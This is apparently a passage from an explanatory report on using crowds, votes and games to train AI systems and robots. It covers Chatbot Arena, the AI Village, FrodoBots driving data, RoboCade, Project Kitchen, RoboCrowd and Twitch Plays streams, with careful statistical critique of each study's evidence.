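People's standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses Arena to study this because many models on the site stay fixed while a changing public judges them over many months. If visitors become less satisfied with a model that has not changed, the cause must be the visitors or their questions. Isbell and colleagues could not make this comparison with Cobot because its behaviour changed along with its users' tastes.

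### From a ranking to a training signal

A vote on Arena does not change either model. To train a reward model on it, a developer needs the request, both answers and the result. The project's paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), announced the release of 100,000 votes for research.

Training a reward model is harder than ranking chatbots, although both can use the same formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that a ranking only requires an estimate of each chatbot's strength. Each chatbot appears in many battles, so mistaken votes tend to average out. A reward model has to score individual answers, including ones that nobody has compared. Most answers on Arena appear in a single battle, and one vote can't show whether 90% or 60% of people would agree with it.

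The value of the votes also depends on the requests users make. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, says Arena's requests accurately reflect how people use language models. They are more varied than questions from a fixed test, but the people who visit a site to compare chatbots may not be typical users.

### AI Village

AI Digest's AI Village, which began in 2025, puts language agents on a live stream and gives them goals that take weeks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, an interview with project founder Adam Binksmith, four agents built on Claude, o3 and Gemini models shared an environment with a group chat and a memory that lasted between sessions. They raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in San Francisco that 23 people attended.

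These results are harder to learn from than a vote on Arena. Donors and guests made a choice, but a donation doesn't show which of the agents' many messages led to it, or whether the agents' work mattered more than the project's novelty. Legion's requesters also judged a whole run at once, but a run with the robot lasted minutes. When a goal takes weeks, far more actions could have caused the result, and there are far fewer results to learn from.

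## Games that record demonstrations for robots

A demonstration shows a machine which actions to copy, which a donation to the AI Village's charity does not do. This is the main advantage of asking players to do a task instead of judging a machine's attempts.

Demonstrations also provide more data per minute of a person's time. In RoboCade, a platform for controlling real robot arms over the internet, policies choose an action 12 times a second, so a 30-second demonstration contains about 360 examples of what to do next. A viewer who watched a Vermont robot for 30 seconds contributed one yes or no. The difference is smaller in practice, because neighbouring moments in a recording are nearly identical. But a demonstration also shows how to do the task, whereas a robot that moves at random might never pick up a bottle for viewers to approve of.

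### Controlling a robot with a phone

Few people own the equipment that laboratories use to control robot arms. *ROBOTURK* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with an iPhone. A simulated robot arm followed the phone as the user moved it, and a web browser on another device showed the result. The phone vibrated when the arm touched something. Each user had a separate simulated robot on a remote server, so the system did not need a rule for combining commands from different users.

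Eight students tried four ways of controlling the arm. To sort objects into bins, they took an average of 151 seconds with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse, 90 with the phone and 79 with a virtual-reality controller. The difference between the phone and the virtual-reality controller was not statistically significant, though a study of eight people could easily miss a small one. Keyboards also tend to move the arm along one axis at a time, and a machine trained by imitation learning copies this unnatural path.

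Lag was much less of a problem than on Twitch. Adding a tenth of a second to the delay in each direction did not significantly change how long the tasks took. When users in California controlled robots on a server in China instead of Oregon, they still finished, but needed 28 seconds longer to sort the objects and 24 seconds longer to fit nuts onto pegs.

Contractors, not players, recorded the main dataset. In 22 hours, they made 3,224 attempts, of which 2,218 succeeded. The successful attempts total 137.5 hours of recordings, so on average at least six people were working at once.

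Mandlekar and colleagues used these recordings as starting points for reinforcement learning. The software placed the robot in a situation from a demonstration, such as already holding a can, and let it learn from there. On a task with a maximum score of 1,000, robots averaged 0 with no demonstrations, 273 with ten and 641 with 1,000 demonstrations. The results varied widely because some training runs never solved the task.

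### Driving robots on real pavements

FrodoBots runs a game in which players use a web browser to drive small wheeled robots through real cities and complete missions. Its first public dataset, FrodoBots-2K, comes from a scavenger hunt and contains about 2,000 hours of driving in more than ten cities. FrodoBots reports over 9,000 driving sessions, an average of about 13 minutes each. The project released a third dataset in 2026, with 14,141 rides by 453 robots in 29 countries, totaling 3,965 hours.

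FrodoBots calls the scavenger hunt a "Drive to Earn" game, although it also offers free test drives, so some of the drivers were not playing just for fun. The hours of driving show that a game can collect a lot of data, but not how much people would drive if they couldn't earn anything.

*Learning to Drive Anywhere with Model-Based Reannotation* (Hirose, Ignatova and colleagues, 2025) compares FrodoBots-2K with other navigation datasets and finds it more than 25 times as large as any of them. But the recordings are poor demonstrations for a machine that simply copies the commands. The robots are cheap, their wheels slip when they turn, and their location sensors are inaccurate. Players differ in skill and adjust their steering to the quirks of a particular robot. They also respond to delayed video, as the Pokémon players did.

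Hirose and colleagues kept the players' camera images but replaced their commands:

1. Software combines the commands with readings from the wheels, GPS and compass to estimate the robot's path. It also removes long pauses. About 700 hours remain.
2. A neural network, the relabeller, receives one camera image and another from up to seven seconds later. It proposes eight speed and steering commands to get from the first place to the second.
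3. A model of the robot's motion calculates where those commands would lead, while another program uses the first image to estimate where the obstacles are. Training adjusts the relabeller to reach the later place smoothly and without collisions.
4. The trained relabeller writes new commands for the whole dataset.
5. A navigation policy called LogoNav learns by imitating the new commands. It steers towards a location instead of an image, and its training includes goals up to 33 seconds ahead.

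In step 3, training reduces the sum over all eight commands of

(distance to the later place)² + (predicted collision)² + (change from one command to the next)².

This formula does not use the player's original command. If a player heads for a gate, swerves left and then corrects to the right, the relabeller can produce a straighter route to where the player was a few seconds later. This route still makes use of the player's decision to head for the gate.

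The researchers also gave the relabeller the robot's previous commands and the length of the delay. Without this information, a remotely controlled robot can overshoot and swing back and forth, much as the Pokémon character would in the corridor.

### What the amateur driving added

On eight short routes, Hirose and colleagues compared the relabeller, which can also drive a robot, with a policy that learned by copying commands. Both could also learn from expert driving that other researchers had collected. The game data in this table had already been filtered in step 1.

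| Training data | Copying policy reached the goal | Relabeller reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expert driving | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Expert driving and 1% of the game data | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Expert driving and all the game data | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A little amateur driving helped the copying policy, but a lot of it seems to have made the policy worse. With the players' raw commands, the policy reached none of the eight goals. Eight routes are too few to measure the differences precisely, but this failure is hard to explain by bad luck.

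In a longer test, the robot had to reach each of seven outdoor goals three times. LogoNav succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts. A policy that imitated the raw commands succeeded in 6, and one whose labels came from the best alternative method succeeded in 13. LogoNav also guided a robot 300 metres among pedestrians, using intermediate goals about 80 metres apart.

These results show that relabelling works, but they are weaker evidence that the game helped. On 24 routes in six countries, the relabeller already reached 20 goals when trained on expert driving alone, and it reached 23 when the researchers added the players' driving. The improvement is encouraging but could be luck.

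The researchers also trained a policy on 100 hours of relabelled YouTube walking tours. It reached seven of eight goals, compared with four for a policy trained only on expert driving. The videos contained no robot commands, so much of the value of the game data may lie in the images, which show people choosing sensible routes, keeping to paths and avoiding pedestrians. If so, a driving game has to compete with existing video, although it has the advantage of showing the world from the robot's height.

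Relabelling would be harder for robot arms. A simple model can predict where a small car will go, but predicting what happens when a gripper squeezes a carton is much harder. Hirose and colleagues also expect the method to be hard to apply to handling objects.

Researchers are still using the driving data. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) combines it with expert recordings from a university campus, but uses only a quarter of the scenes because training on all of them would have taken too long. Some projects are now limited by computing time rather than by how many hours players have recorded.

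### How RoboCade turns a chore into a game

RoboCade records demonstrations on a real robot arm. The player holds a small 3D-printed arm called GELLO, and the robot's joints copy the movements of GELLO's joints. Mirchandani and colleagues chose GELLO because hobbyists can build it cheaply and beginners had preferred it to a 3D mouse or a virtual-reality controller. One of the researchers, Michael Cho, co-founded FrodoBots.

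Players see a live 3D picture of the objects and a virtual copy of the robot in the browser. The viewpoint moves with the arm to give a sense of depth, and a virtual beam shows where the hand is pointing. The gripper lights up when it grasps something. A progress bar displays the time limit, and success triggers sounds and visual effects. Players earn points and badges under a username and avatar, and a public leaderboard ranks them by total points. They can also share a link that lets other people watch but not control the robot.

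The tasks are also games. The researchers started with three useful but dull jobs, called target tasks, and designed a more entertaining version of each.

| Target task | Game version |
|---|---|
| ArrangeDesk: move a USB adapter and a computer mouse to the other side of a desk and line them up | SceneTwins: move two animal blocks to match a picture projected onto the table in the browser |
| ScanBottle: pick up a small bottle and show its barcode to a scanner | GroceryCheckout: scan toy groceries from a receipt and put them in a basket |
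| PackBox: put a roll of tape in a cardboard box and close the lid | AnimalDorms: return toy animals to boxes of the same colour |

Four rules guided the design of each game version. It should have a story, such as helping an animal find its home, and its goals should vary so that players do not repeat exactly the same job. It should be challenging but possible for a beginner, and it must share at least one skill with the target task. For example, scanning a toy milk carton and scanning a bottle both require the robot to grasp an object and turn it towards a camera, even though the exact movements differ.

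The third rule sometimes makes the game easier than the job. The bottle in ScanBottle has a narrow cap that is hard to grip, so GroceryCheckout uses objects that are easier to grasp. AnimalDorms leaves out the hardest part of PackBox, closing the lid, which requires precise movement. Players never demonstrate that step, so the robot has to learn it from other recordings.

### Co-training on the game recordings

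Mirchandani and colleagues recorded 80 ordinary demonstrations each for ArrangeDesk and ScanBottle and 150 for PackBox, plus 200 demonstrations of each game version through RoboCade. They trained one policy on the ordinary demonstrations alone and another on both sets (co-training). Both policies trained for the same number of steps, and in co-training, game demonstrations made up half of every batch. Each policy attempted its target task 25 times.

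Co-training raised the success rate from 12% to 28% on ArrangeDesk, by 56 percentage points on ScanBottle and by 16 points on PackBox. Most of the gains on ScanBottle and PackBox came from finding and grasping objects, which the players had practised with a wider range of objects and positions. The success rate on ScanBottle also rose by about 20 points when the bottle started in places that the ordinary demonstrations had not covered.

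The ArrangeDesk result is less certain than it sounds, because 12% and 28% are only 3 and 7 successes in 25 trials. Suppose the game data made no difference, so that the ten successes fell at random among the 50 trials. The probability that exactly k of them belong to the first policy is

P(k) = C(25, k) × C(25, 10 − k) / C(50, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the cases in which one policy beats the other by at least four gives 0.29. Luck alone would therefore produce a gap this large in almost three out of ten such experiments. A 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −7 to +37 points.

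PackBox also improved by four successes in 25, which is not statistically significant whatever the starting rate. The ScanBottle gain of 14 successes is much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments. All three tasks improved, which also supports a real effect. However, these calculations only account for chance in the trials. Retraining the policies from a different random start could also change the results.

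The researchers repeated the test on ScanBottle and PackBox with π0.5, a large model already trained on many other robot recordings. With objects in familiar positions, game data added 12 points on ScanBottle and nothing on PackBox. In unfamiliar positions, it added 48 points on ScanBottle and 36 on PackBox. Gaps that large in 25 trials are unlikely to be luck. This is perhaps the best evidence for RoboCade, because a varied game may be most useful for preparing a robot for situations that ordinary demonstrations leave out.

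Neither experiment tests whether the data need to come from a game. The co-trained policies learned from 200 extra game recordings, but 200 ordinary recordings of the same toys might have helped just as much. The experiments do show that a task designed for fun can produce useful data, which was the researchers' main concern. Whether fun makes the data cheaper to collect depends on who is willing to record them.

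### Who recorded the demonstrations?

Mirchandani and colleagues do not say who recorded the 200 demonstrations of each game. The 18 volunteers in their user study each played every game three times through RoboCade, so they could have supplied at most 54 demonstrations per game. At least 146 per game must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the researchers themselves.

Practised operators tend to make smoother recordings than beginners, so if experts recorded most of the data, the training results show that the games are useful but not that a crowd's play would be. Hirose and colleagues' experience with amateur driving is a reason to test crowd play separately. Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge that quality control could be difficult with beginners and suggest awarding points for good movements.

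The RoboCade user study shows that beginners can operate the system. Seven of the 18 participants were in a different US state from the robot. Everyone used both RoboCade and a plain version with the same GELLO arm but an ordinary view from several cameras, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants completed 77.1% of tasks with RoboCade and 69.7% with the plain version, a difference of about 12 successes out of 162 if everyone made all nine attempts with each version.

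Participants also rated RoboCade 24% more enjoyable, 27% more intuitive and 24% more motivating than the plain version. It scored 71.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for the plain version. The advantage in the ratings was clearest for SceneTwins and GroceryCheckout, and only marginally significant for AnimalDorms. The researchers attributed the weaker result to the AnimalDorms task being short and easy.

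It is unclear how much of this was due to the game elements. RoboCade also gave players a better view of the scene, with a moving 3D picture and a beam that helped them judge distances. These features could make a robot easier to control, and therefore more enjoyable to use, even without points or confetti. Testing the 3D view without the game elements would have separated the two effects. The study also lasted an hour or less, so it could not measure whether people would come back once the novelty wore off.

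### Cooking in virtual reality

RoboCade needs a real robot arm for each simultaneous player. *From Gameplay to Policy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Kitchen, a game that collects data without a robot. Players wear a virtual-reality headset and cook with their bare hands. They follow recipes, unlock cuisines from different regions and make choices that change the story. The software records the objects and the positions of 26 joints in each hand 30 times a second.

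The rules of the game label the recordings automatically. Every step of a recipe has a condition that the software can check, such as whether an ingredient is in the pan or how many items are on a plate. For liquids, it calculates

volume = fill level × capacity.

The game's software has to check conditions such as how full a jug is to decide when to move on to the next step. If a one-litre jug goes from 80% full to 60% full, the player has poured out 200 millilitres. The software can therefore mark where each action ends and whether it succeeded without anyone watching the recording. By contrast, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a large collection of videos of people cooking, needed 89,977 manual annotations.

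A robot cannot simply copy the players' hands. Li and colleagues used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a gripper that opens and closes like a pair of tongs, so it has no fingers to match the player's. Their method, Game2Policy, transfers two simpler pieces of information from each grasp:

- The contact point is where the player's palm was when the hand closed. The software marks this spot in the images from the preceding 1.5 seconds, so that a machine can learn to predict from an image where a person is about to grasp.
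- The sub-goal is how far the hand then moved and how much it turned.

The software calculates the first part of the sub-goal as

movement = Rᵀ × (palm position at the end − palm position at the grasp),

where R describes which way the palm was facing at the grasp. Multiplying by Rᵀ expresses the movement from the hand's point of view, such as "20 centimetres forward and 10 up". The numbers are then the same wherever the player was standing in the kitchen.

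A small neural network learns to predict contact points and sub-goals from a single image. It can suggest several contact points, since a person might pick up a bowl by either side. The robot's policy receives these predictions along with its other inputs, and both networks are trained together on a few demonstrations of the real task. The predictions are hints, and the policy still has to learn from the demonstrations how to move the robot.

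### Did the cooking game help?

Li and colleagues trained their network on ten hours of play and tested it with three types of policy on three simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. With five ordinary demonstrations per task, the game data raised the average success rate by about 10 points, from 64.8% to 74.7%. With 50, the gain was only 4.3 points, presumably because a policy can learn where to grasp from that many demonstrations without hints.

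A control experiment makes it more likely that training on the game caused the improvement. The researchers gave some policies the same extra network without first training it on the game. With five demonstrations, these policies did no better on average than policies without the network. In a further test with one type of policy, removing the contact points (hints about where to grasp) lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, and removing the sub-goals (hints about where to go next) lowered it by 3.1.

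On the real robot, the team recorded ten demonstrations for each of three skills.

| Skill | Without game data | With game data |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pouring | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Using a tool | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) |

The total rose by 18.3 points. By the same calculation as for ArrangeDesk, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Policies with the untrained extra network succeeded in 28 of 60 trials, and luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one between them and the game-trained policies about 3% of the time. The evidence is stronger than for ArrangeDesk, partly because there were more trials, but it is still weak for any one skill.

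Li and colleagues also claim that play is more varied than recordings made for a simulation. Players approached objects from a wider range of directions than in two standard sets of simulated demonstrations, and a typical sequence of play linked about 18 contacts with objects, compared with one in the simulated sets. Some of this difference is due to the recipes, which require a player to handle many things in a row, while the simulated tasks are short. The researchers did not test whether the extra variety was what helped the robot.

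In a separate study, ten people compared the cooking game with ordinary remote control of a robot. They reported less arm fatigue and mental effort with the game and were more satisfied with their performance. As with RoboCade, the two methods differed in several ways, and cooking with bare hands may be less tiring than operating a robot even without a story or new cuisines to unlock.

### Another robot game from 2026

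*Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (Zhang, Huang and Ye, 2026) describes a game in which players wear a headset and control a simulated Unitree G1 robot that walks through a room, picks up rubbish and drops it in a bin. Players steer it with a thumbstick and move its arms with hand-held controllers, while a trained network keeps it walking. Software rearranges the furniture between rounds and detects when the rubbish lands in the bin, so nobody has to tidy up or check the result.

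Only successful rounds enter the dataset, and a leaderboard shows the five fastest times. This could encourage efficient demonstrations, but it could also reward players for throwing rubbish at the bin, which robots should not learn to copy. The ESP Game's scoring had a similar side effect, encouraging players to enter obvious words.

The researchers recorded 17 easy rounds and 9 hard ones but did not train a policy on them. They measured how much of the robot's range of movement the recordings covered. They divided each joint's range into 20 parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least one recorded moment. In the easy rounds, the recordings covered 95% of the parts for the body joints. High coverage was not difficult to reach, because the dataset had 26,882 moments and one was enough to cover a part. The measure also treats each joint separately, so it does not show how many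 combinations of positions the players used.

The recordings are also unevenly timed. Hard rounds lasted about twice as long as easy ones but contained fewer recorded moments on average, which implies that the software recorded about 39 moments a second in easy rounds and 17 in hard ones. A policy trained as if the moments were equally spaced would learn the wrong speeds, so anyone training on the data would need to correct for the difference.

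### From volunteers in a study to a crowd

Neither RoboCade nor Project Kitchen has shown that many people want to play it. RoboCade's published results come from 18 participants. Li and colleagues tested Project Kitchen with ten people and do not report how many players produced its ten hours of training data. FrodoBots' third dataset is about 400 times as long as Project Kitchen's.

The two games would face different obstacles if they opened to the public. RoboCade's players need a GELLO arm, and a robot arm can serve only one of them at a time. Real objects also have to be reset to their starting positions after each attempt. Members of the same group had let passers-by operate robot arms in a university café, but the number of robots limited that project too. Project Kitchen avoids these limits because every player has a virtual kitchen and can use an ordinary headset. Li and colleagues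 plan to release it and collect data from a wider population, but they still have to find people who would choose it over other games on their headsets.

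## How many people take part and how long they stay

Projects that have tried to teach robots with help from unpaid members of the public have mostly attracted between a few hundred and a thousand people, even though almost anyone with an internet connection can join an online game or stream. Twitch Plays Pokémon, which was not trying to teach robots, drew more than a thousand times as many.

### Counting the crowd

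Twitch (2014) reported on its blog that 1,165,140 people typed commands during the 16 days and almost 8 hours the crowd took to finish Pokémon Red. More than nine million people watched, so roughly one viewer in eight took part. Game Informer's *Twitch Shares Twitch Plays Pokémon Viewership Stats* (2014) gives the peak number of viewers as 121,000, though some accounts say that this many people played at once. About a week into the game, 60,000 to 70,000 people were usually watching, and at least 10% of them were typing.

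| Stream | Days | People | New people per day | What they typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch Plays Pokémon | 16 | 1,165,140 | About 71,000 | Over 122 million commands |
| Twitch Plays Robotics, 2015 | 22 | 424 | About 19 | 7,503 votes |
| Twitch Plays Robotics, 2017 | 31 | 550 | About 18 | 17,229 votes, including 4,982 likes or dislikes |
| Twitch Plays Robotics, 2019–2020 | 289 | 1,058 in chat, of whom 827 voted | About 4 | About 31,000 votes |

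The numbers of new people per day are estimates, calculated by dividing the total number of people by the length of the stream. The 31,000 votes are also an estimate, based on the average of 38 votes per person that Matthews and Bongard report.

Each person counts once in this table, however often they came back, so the daily figures show how fast new people joined a stream rather than how many were there on a given day. The daily figures also make long streams look worse, because publicity brings in more people at the start than later. The last robot stream had the lowest daily figure but the largest total. The 424 people in 2015 may include some who only chatted, since the software treated most short messages as proposals for a command.

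How many people are present at once depends on how long they stay:

average number present = arrivals per hour × average stay in hours.

Twitch's viewers watched for more than a billion minutes in total, an average of about 42,500 people at a time. The Vermont group did not report how long its viewers stayed. If the 19 new people a day in 2015 had each stayed for half an hour and never come back, an average of 0.4 people would have been present at a time, or 1.6 if they had stayed for two hours. Visitors probably arrived in bursts after the group advertised the stream, but many who came at other times must have been alone in the chat.

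### Robots without an audience

The Vermont server kept simulating robots whether or not anyone was watching. In 2015, viewers voted on 6,388 of the 57,108 runs, or about 11%. They saw a larger share than that, because people can watch without voting. In 2017, viewers cast about one yes or no vote for every seven runs, so at most about 14% of the runs received a vote. For 2019–2020, the share was 1.2% by Matthews and Bongard's count, or about 3.4% if the server showed one pair every 30 seconds.

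Running a stream all day lets people in every time zone take part, but when the audience is small, few people are watching at any one time. The last stream received about 109 votes a day. If it had opened for one advertised hour each day and the same people had come, it would have shown 120 pairs a day and received nearly one vote for each, and the viewers would have watched together. The group did not try this, and some regulars might not have been free at the chosen hour.

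### A few people do much of the work

One viewer of the last robot stream voted 3,963 times. At one vote per pair, that takes at least 33 hours. If the average of 38 votes is for the 827 people who voted, this viewer cast about an eighth of all votes.

It is less clear how often a typical viewer voted. Matthews and Bongard write that most participants voted only once, but they also report a median of six votes. These statements conflict, because if more than half had voted once, the median would be one. They may have meant that one was the most common number of votes.

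User M gave nearly a fifth of the feedback to Cobot, the LambdaMOO chat program, but that feedback shaped only User M's own policy. Twitch Plays Robotics pooled everyone's votes, so a single enthusiast could strongly affect which robots survived.

The Pokémon crowd was also uneven. Aleta and Moreno counted how many commands each player sent during the 15 hours at the ledge:

| Commands sent | Share of players |
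|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 46% |
| 3 or 4 | 18% |
| 5 to 7 | 13% |
| 8 to 14 | 12% |
| 15 to 25 | 6% |
| More than 25 | 5% |

Based on these figures, the busiest 5% of players sent at least about 18% of the commands. That would be their share if each of them sent only 26 commands and everyone else sent the maximum for their group, and the real share was probably much higher. Over the whole game, players sent an average of about 105 commands each, so a minority must have played for a long time.

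Nearly half the players at the ledge in the Pokémon stream left after one or two commands, but this hardly mattered because others replaced them. A robot stream with a handful of visitors a day depends much more on whether each one stays.

### Names, points and silver robots

The Vermont group tried several ways to keep its viewers interested. In 2015, the screen showed a viewer's user name when the software received a valid message from that viewer, so people could see that their input counted. Anetsberger and Bongard thought this was enough for a study of that size. They ended the stream after 22 days because hardly anyone was still using it.

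The 2017 version added points and showed the five viewers with the highest scores. It also showed the score of whoever had typed last, so a newcomer appeared on screen immediately. Mahoor and colleagues introduced the hourly silver robots partly to hold viewers' interest. In the last stream, viewers rarely used their points to unlock the ten extra environments.

The average number of votes per person rose from 18 in 2015 to 22 in 2017, not counting likes and dislikes, and to 38 in 2019–2020. The new incentives may have contributed, but the group changed many other things at the same time. The last stream ran 13 times as long as the first, which gave regular viewers more time to vote. Voting had also become easier, requiring one letter instead of two. None of the streams had a comparison group without points or new robots, so nobody knows whether these incentives helped.

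### Candy and hard tasks in a café

*RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by some of the researchers behind RoboCade, looked at incentives more directly. The team put a pair of robot arms in a university café for two weeks and let passers-by use them. Visitors moved two "leader" arms by hand, and two "follower" arms behind clear plastic copied the movements. This equipment, called ALOHA, lets beginners attempt fairly delicate jobs, such as opening a plastic bag.

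Visitors tapped their university cards, agreed to take part and completed a tutorial that took less than a minute. The researchers kept it short because people who tested an early version wanted to use the robot straight away instead of reading instructions or watching a video. A tablet then offered two tasks. Visitors could use the robot to drop a piece of candy in a marked zone and keep the candy if they succeeded, or they could play with the robot however they liked.

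The researchers changed the tasks twice and compared how much time visitors spent on each:

| Days | Task A | Task B | Time on B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up a Tootsie Roll | Pick up a Hi-Chew | 2 times as much |
| 2–5 | Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | Take a cup and fill it from a jelly bean dispenser | 1.5 times as much |
| 6–11 | Pick up a Hi-Chew from a bin | Open a bag, take out a Hi-Chew and close the bag | 4.2 times as much |

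The first comparison tests whether a better prize attracts more work. In a separate survey of 16 people, 81% preferred Hi-Chews to Tootsie Rolls. The two tasks were almost equally difficult, so the candy is a good explanation for the difference in work, although the comparison lasted only one day.

In the other two comparisons, task B was much harder. Both tasks offered the same prize in the last comparison, and 62% of people in the survey preferred the Hershey's Kiss to the jelly beans. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that visitors were drawn to challenging tasks for their own sake.

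This conclusion is weaker than it looks because hard tasks take longer. If opening the bag, taking out the candy and closing the bag takes four times as long as picking a candy from a bin, visitors who tried both tasks equally often would spend four times as long on the bag. The hard tasks were also worth 20 points on the leaderboard, and the easy ones 10. It would have been better to give both kinds of task the same points and count how often people chose each.

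The leaderboard's effect is similarly unclear because visitors chose whether to look at it. Those who looked gave significantly more demonstrations, and better ones on average. But keen visitors may have been more curious about their scores, and those who stayed longer had more chances to check. The researchers could have tested the leaderboard's effect by hiding it from a random half of the visitors.

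231 people used the robot in 817 sessions, or about 3.5 sessions each. The café brought in about 21 new people a day, slightly more than the 2015 Vermont stream, which was open to people anywhere in the world. Visitors spent 54% of their time on the tasks, 10% on the tutorial and 36% on free play, such as trying to unwrap the candy with the robot.

Most visitors agreed that the robot was intuitive and fun to control. But those who rated it highly made both good and bad demonstrations, so high enjoyment ratings like RoboCade's don't guarantee good data.

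### What the robots learned from the visitors

Before training, the researchers labelled by hand the task and quality of each part of the 817 recorded sessions. A smooth movement with no more than two retries earned the top score of 3. The visitors had saved the researchers some work, but the labelling created additional work.

The team also recorded 30 to 100 expert demonstrations of each task and trained policies in three ways. One policy learned only from expert recordings, another learned from a mixture of expert and café recordings, and a third started with the mixture and finished with expert recordings alone. Each policy had 40 attempts.

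| Task | Experts only | Mixture | Mixture, then experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Chew, day 1 | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Tootsie Roll | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Hershey's Kiss | 20% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hi-Chew from the bin, days 6–11 | 20% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Jelly beans | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Hi-Chew from the bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

The first four rows show success rates. No policy completed the last two tasks, so the researchers scored partial progress on them out of 100.

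Simply mixing in the visitors' recordings made the results worse on four of the six tasks. The robots copied some bad habits, such as grabbing several candies at once. Finishing the training with expert recordings reduced this problem, and the resulting policies did better than the experts-only ones on four tasks. They also still tried again after a failed grasp, a useful habit that the experts had not demonstrated.

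The largest gain in success rate was from 20% to 40%, or 8 more successes in 40 attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. On the jelly bean task, the visitors' recordings seriously hurt performance even with the extra expert training. Mirchandani and colleagues note that people performed this task in especially varied ways.

The recordings also helped with a task that no visitor had tried, opening a bag of tools. A policy that learned from 50 expert demonstrations slid the bag open 60% of the time, while one that had first learned from the visitors' attempts to open the candy bag did so 80% of the time. This may be a better use of a crowd than asking it for finished demonstrations, because even clumsy visitors can give a robot practice in a skill that experts then refine.

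### Joining the dots

Another Vermont project asked volunteers to design robots instead of judging them. In *Combining Computational and Social Effort for Collaborative Problem Solving*, Wagy and Bongard (2015) invited people from the discussion site Reddit to draw a robot by joining dots on a five-by-five grid. Each line became a body part, and each dot at the end of a line became a joint or a cluster of joints. Volunteers tried to make a robot that moved as far as possible in 15 seconds.

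When a volunteer clicked "go", a search program on the volunteer's computer set which joints moved together and which moved in the opposite direction. All the joints swung back and forth at the same speed. Each further click made a few random changes to the best version so far, and the program kept any improvement.

The site randomly assigned each volunteer to one of two groups. People in one group could see and copy each other's designs, while those in the other saw only their own. After each group had completed 2,839 runs, the sharing group's 30 best designs moved an average of 16.5 times the length of one body part, compared with 14.5 for the other group's.

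Wagy and Bongard conclude that collaboration helped. The difference is statistically significant, but their test treats the 30 designs as independent, which is doubtful in a group where people copied each other. As many as 210 people worked on a single design. The study also had only one crowd of each kind, so one lucky early design could have improved many later ones.

The sharing group continued and eventually had 947 members, who each tried an average of 5.6 designs. Their best robot moved 31.7 units. The best robot from 500 runs of a program that designed robots without human help moved 28.0. The volunteers may have succeeded because they liked symmetry. Of their 30 best designs, 25 were perfectly symmetrical, compared with one of the program's. However, the program used a different method to control the joints, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the people contributed.

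This arrangement suited a small audience much better than a live stream. A robot ran only when someone clicked "go", so the project didn't simulate robots when nobody was watching. The site stored earlier designs, so volunteers could build on them without anyone else being online. They also saw the result of their own idea within seconds.

### How quickly interest fades

Activity in the group that worked alone fell by 99.9% in six days. Wagy and Bongard give the daily number of participants as 2,805, 2,108, 615, 164, 117 and 3. These can't all be people who designed robots, since Wagy and Bongard report only 367 participants for that group. The figures may count visits to the site or clicks.

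Sessions in the café also became less frequent, falling from 129 on the first day to an average of 95 a day on days 2 to 5 and 51 a day on days 6 to 11. The change of tasks may explain some of this decline, because people who spend longer on a difficult task fit in fewer sessions. On most days, more than two thirds of the users were new, so the robot relied on a steady flow of passers-by.

Twitch Plays Pokémon began with only a few dozen viewers, then gained about 25,000 new players on the second day and almost 75,000 on the third. Aleta and Moreno fitted a curve to the daily arrivals, in which the number of new players on day t is proportional to

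t^1.66 × e^(−0.41t).

The first factor makes the number grow at the start, and the second eventually makes it shrink. The curve peaks at 1.66 / 0.41, or about four days after the start. By day 10, it is falling by about 22% a day. Arrivals therefore dropped off within a week, as they did for the smaller projects, but so many people had come, and enough of them stayed, that a large crowd remained at the end.

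### What the Pokémon crowd had

Some differences between the Pokémon and robot streams are well documented. Pokémon belonged to a hugely successful series of games, and the crowd had a clear goal and could see its progress, while the robot streams had no endpoint. The Pokémon character was nearly always responding to somebody's command, whereas votes on the robots took effect later, if at all. The Pokémon players also turned the game's accidents into a shared story, with jokes, fan art and a mock religion.

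It is much harder to say which of these differences brought people in. Aleta and Moreno suggest that frustration may have been part of the appeal. They compare the event to games such as QWOP, which people play because the deliberately awkward controls are maddening. The chat log shows that players were frustrated, but not that they stayed because of it. Frustration alone can't be enough, because the 2015 Vermont audience, which mostly voted no, was also very frustrated.

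Novelty probably mattered too. The day after the first Pokémon game ended, the developer started another that viewers could control in much the same way, but fewer people watched. The first Vermont stream opened 20 months after Twitch Plays Pokémon began, when letting a chat control a program was no longer new.

Having a large audience may also have helped a stream keep new viewers. Newcomers to the Pokémon stream found thousands of people arguing about what to do next, while the robot stream might have had no other viewers. This would help explain why such similar formats had such different audiences, but it is a guess, since nobody asked the people who left either stream why.

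The Vermont group could have tested one of these explanations by letting viewers steer the robots in some weeks and judge them in others. If viewers stayed much longer when they could steer, immediate control would be a large part of the attraction.

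## Who takes part and whose judgements are recorded

People who watched a Vermont stream without voting left no record of their judgements, so the robots learned only from those who chose to take part. Researchers call this self-selection, and it can make a crowd's judgements differ from those of the wider public.

### From the public to the votes

People have to hear about a project before they can join it. Some of those who join stay, and some of those who stay contribute far more than others, so small differences at each step compound.

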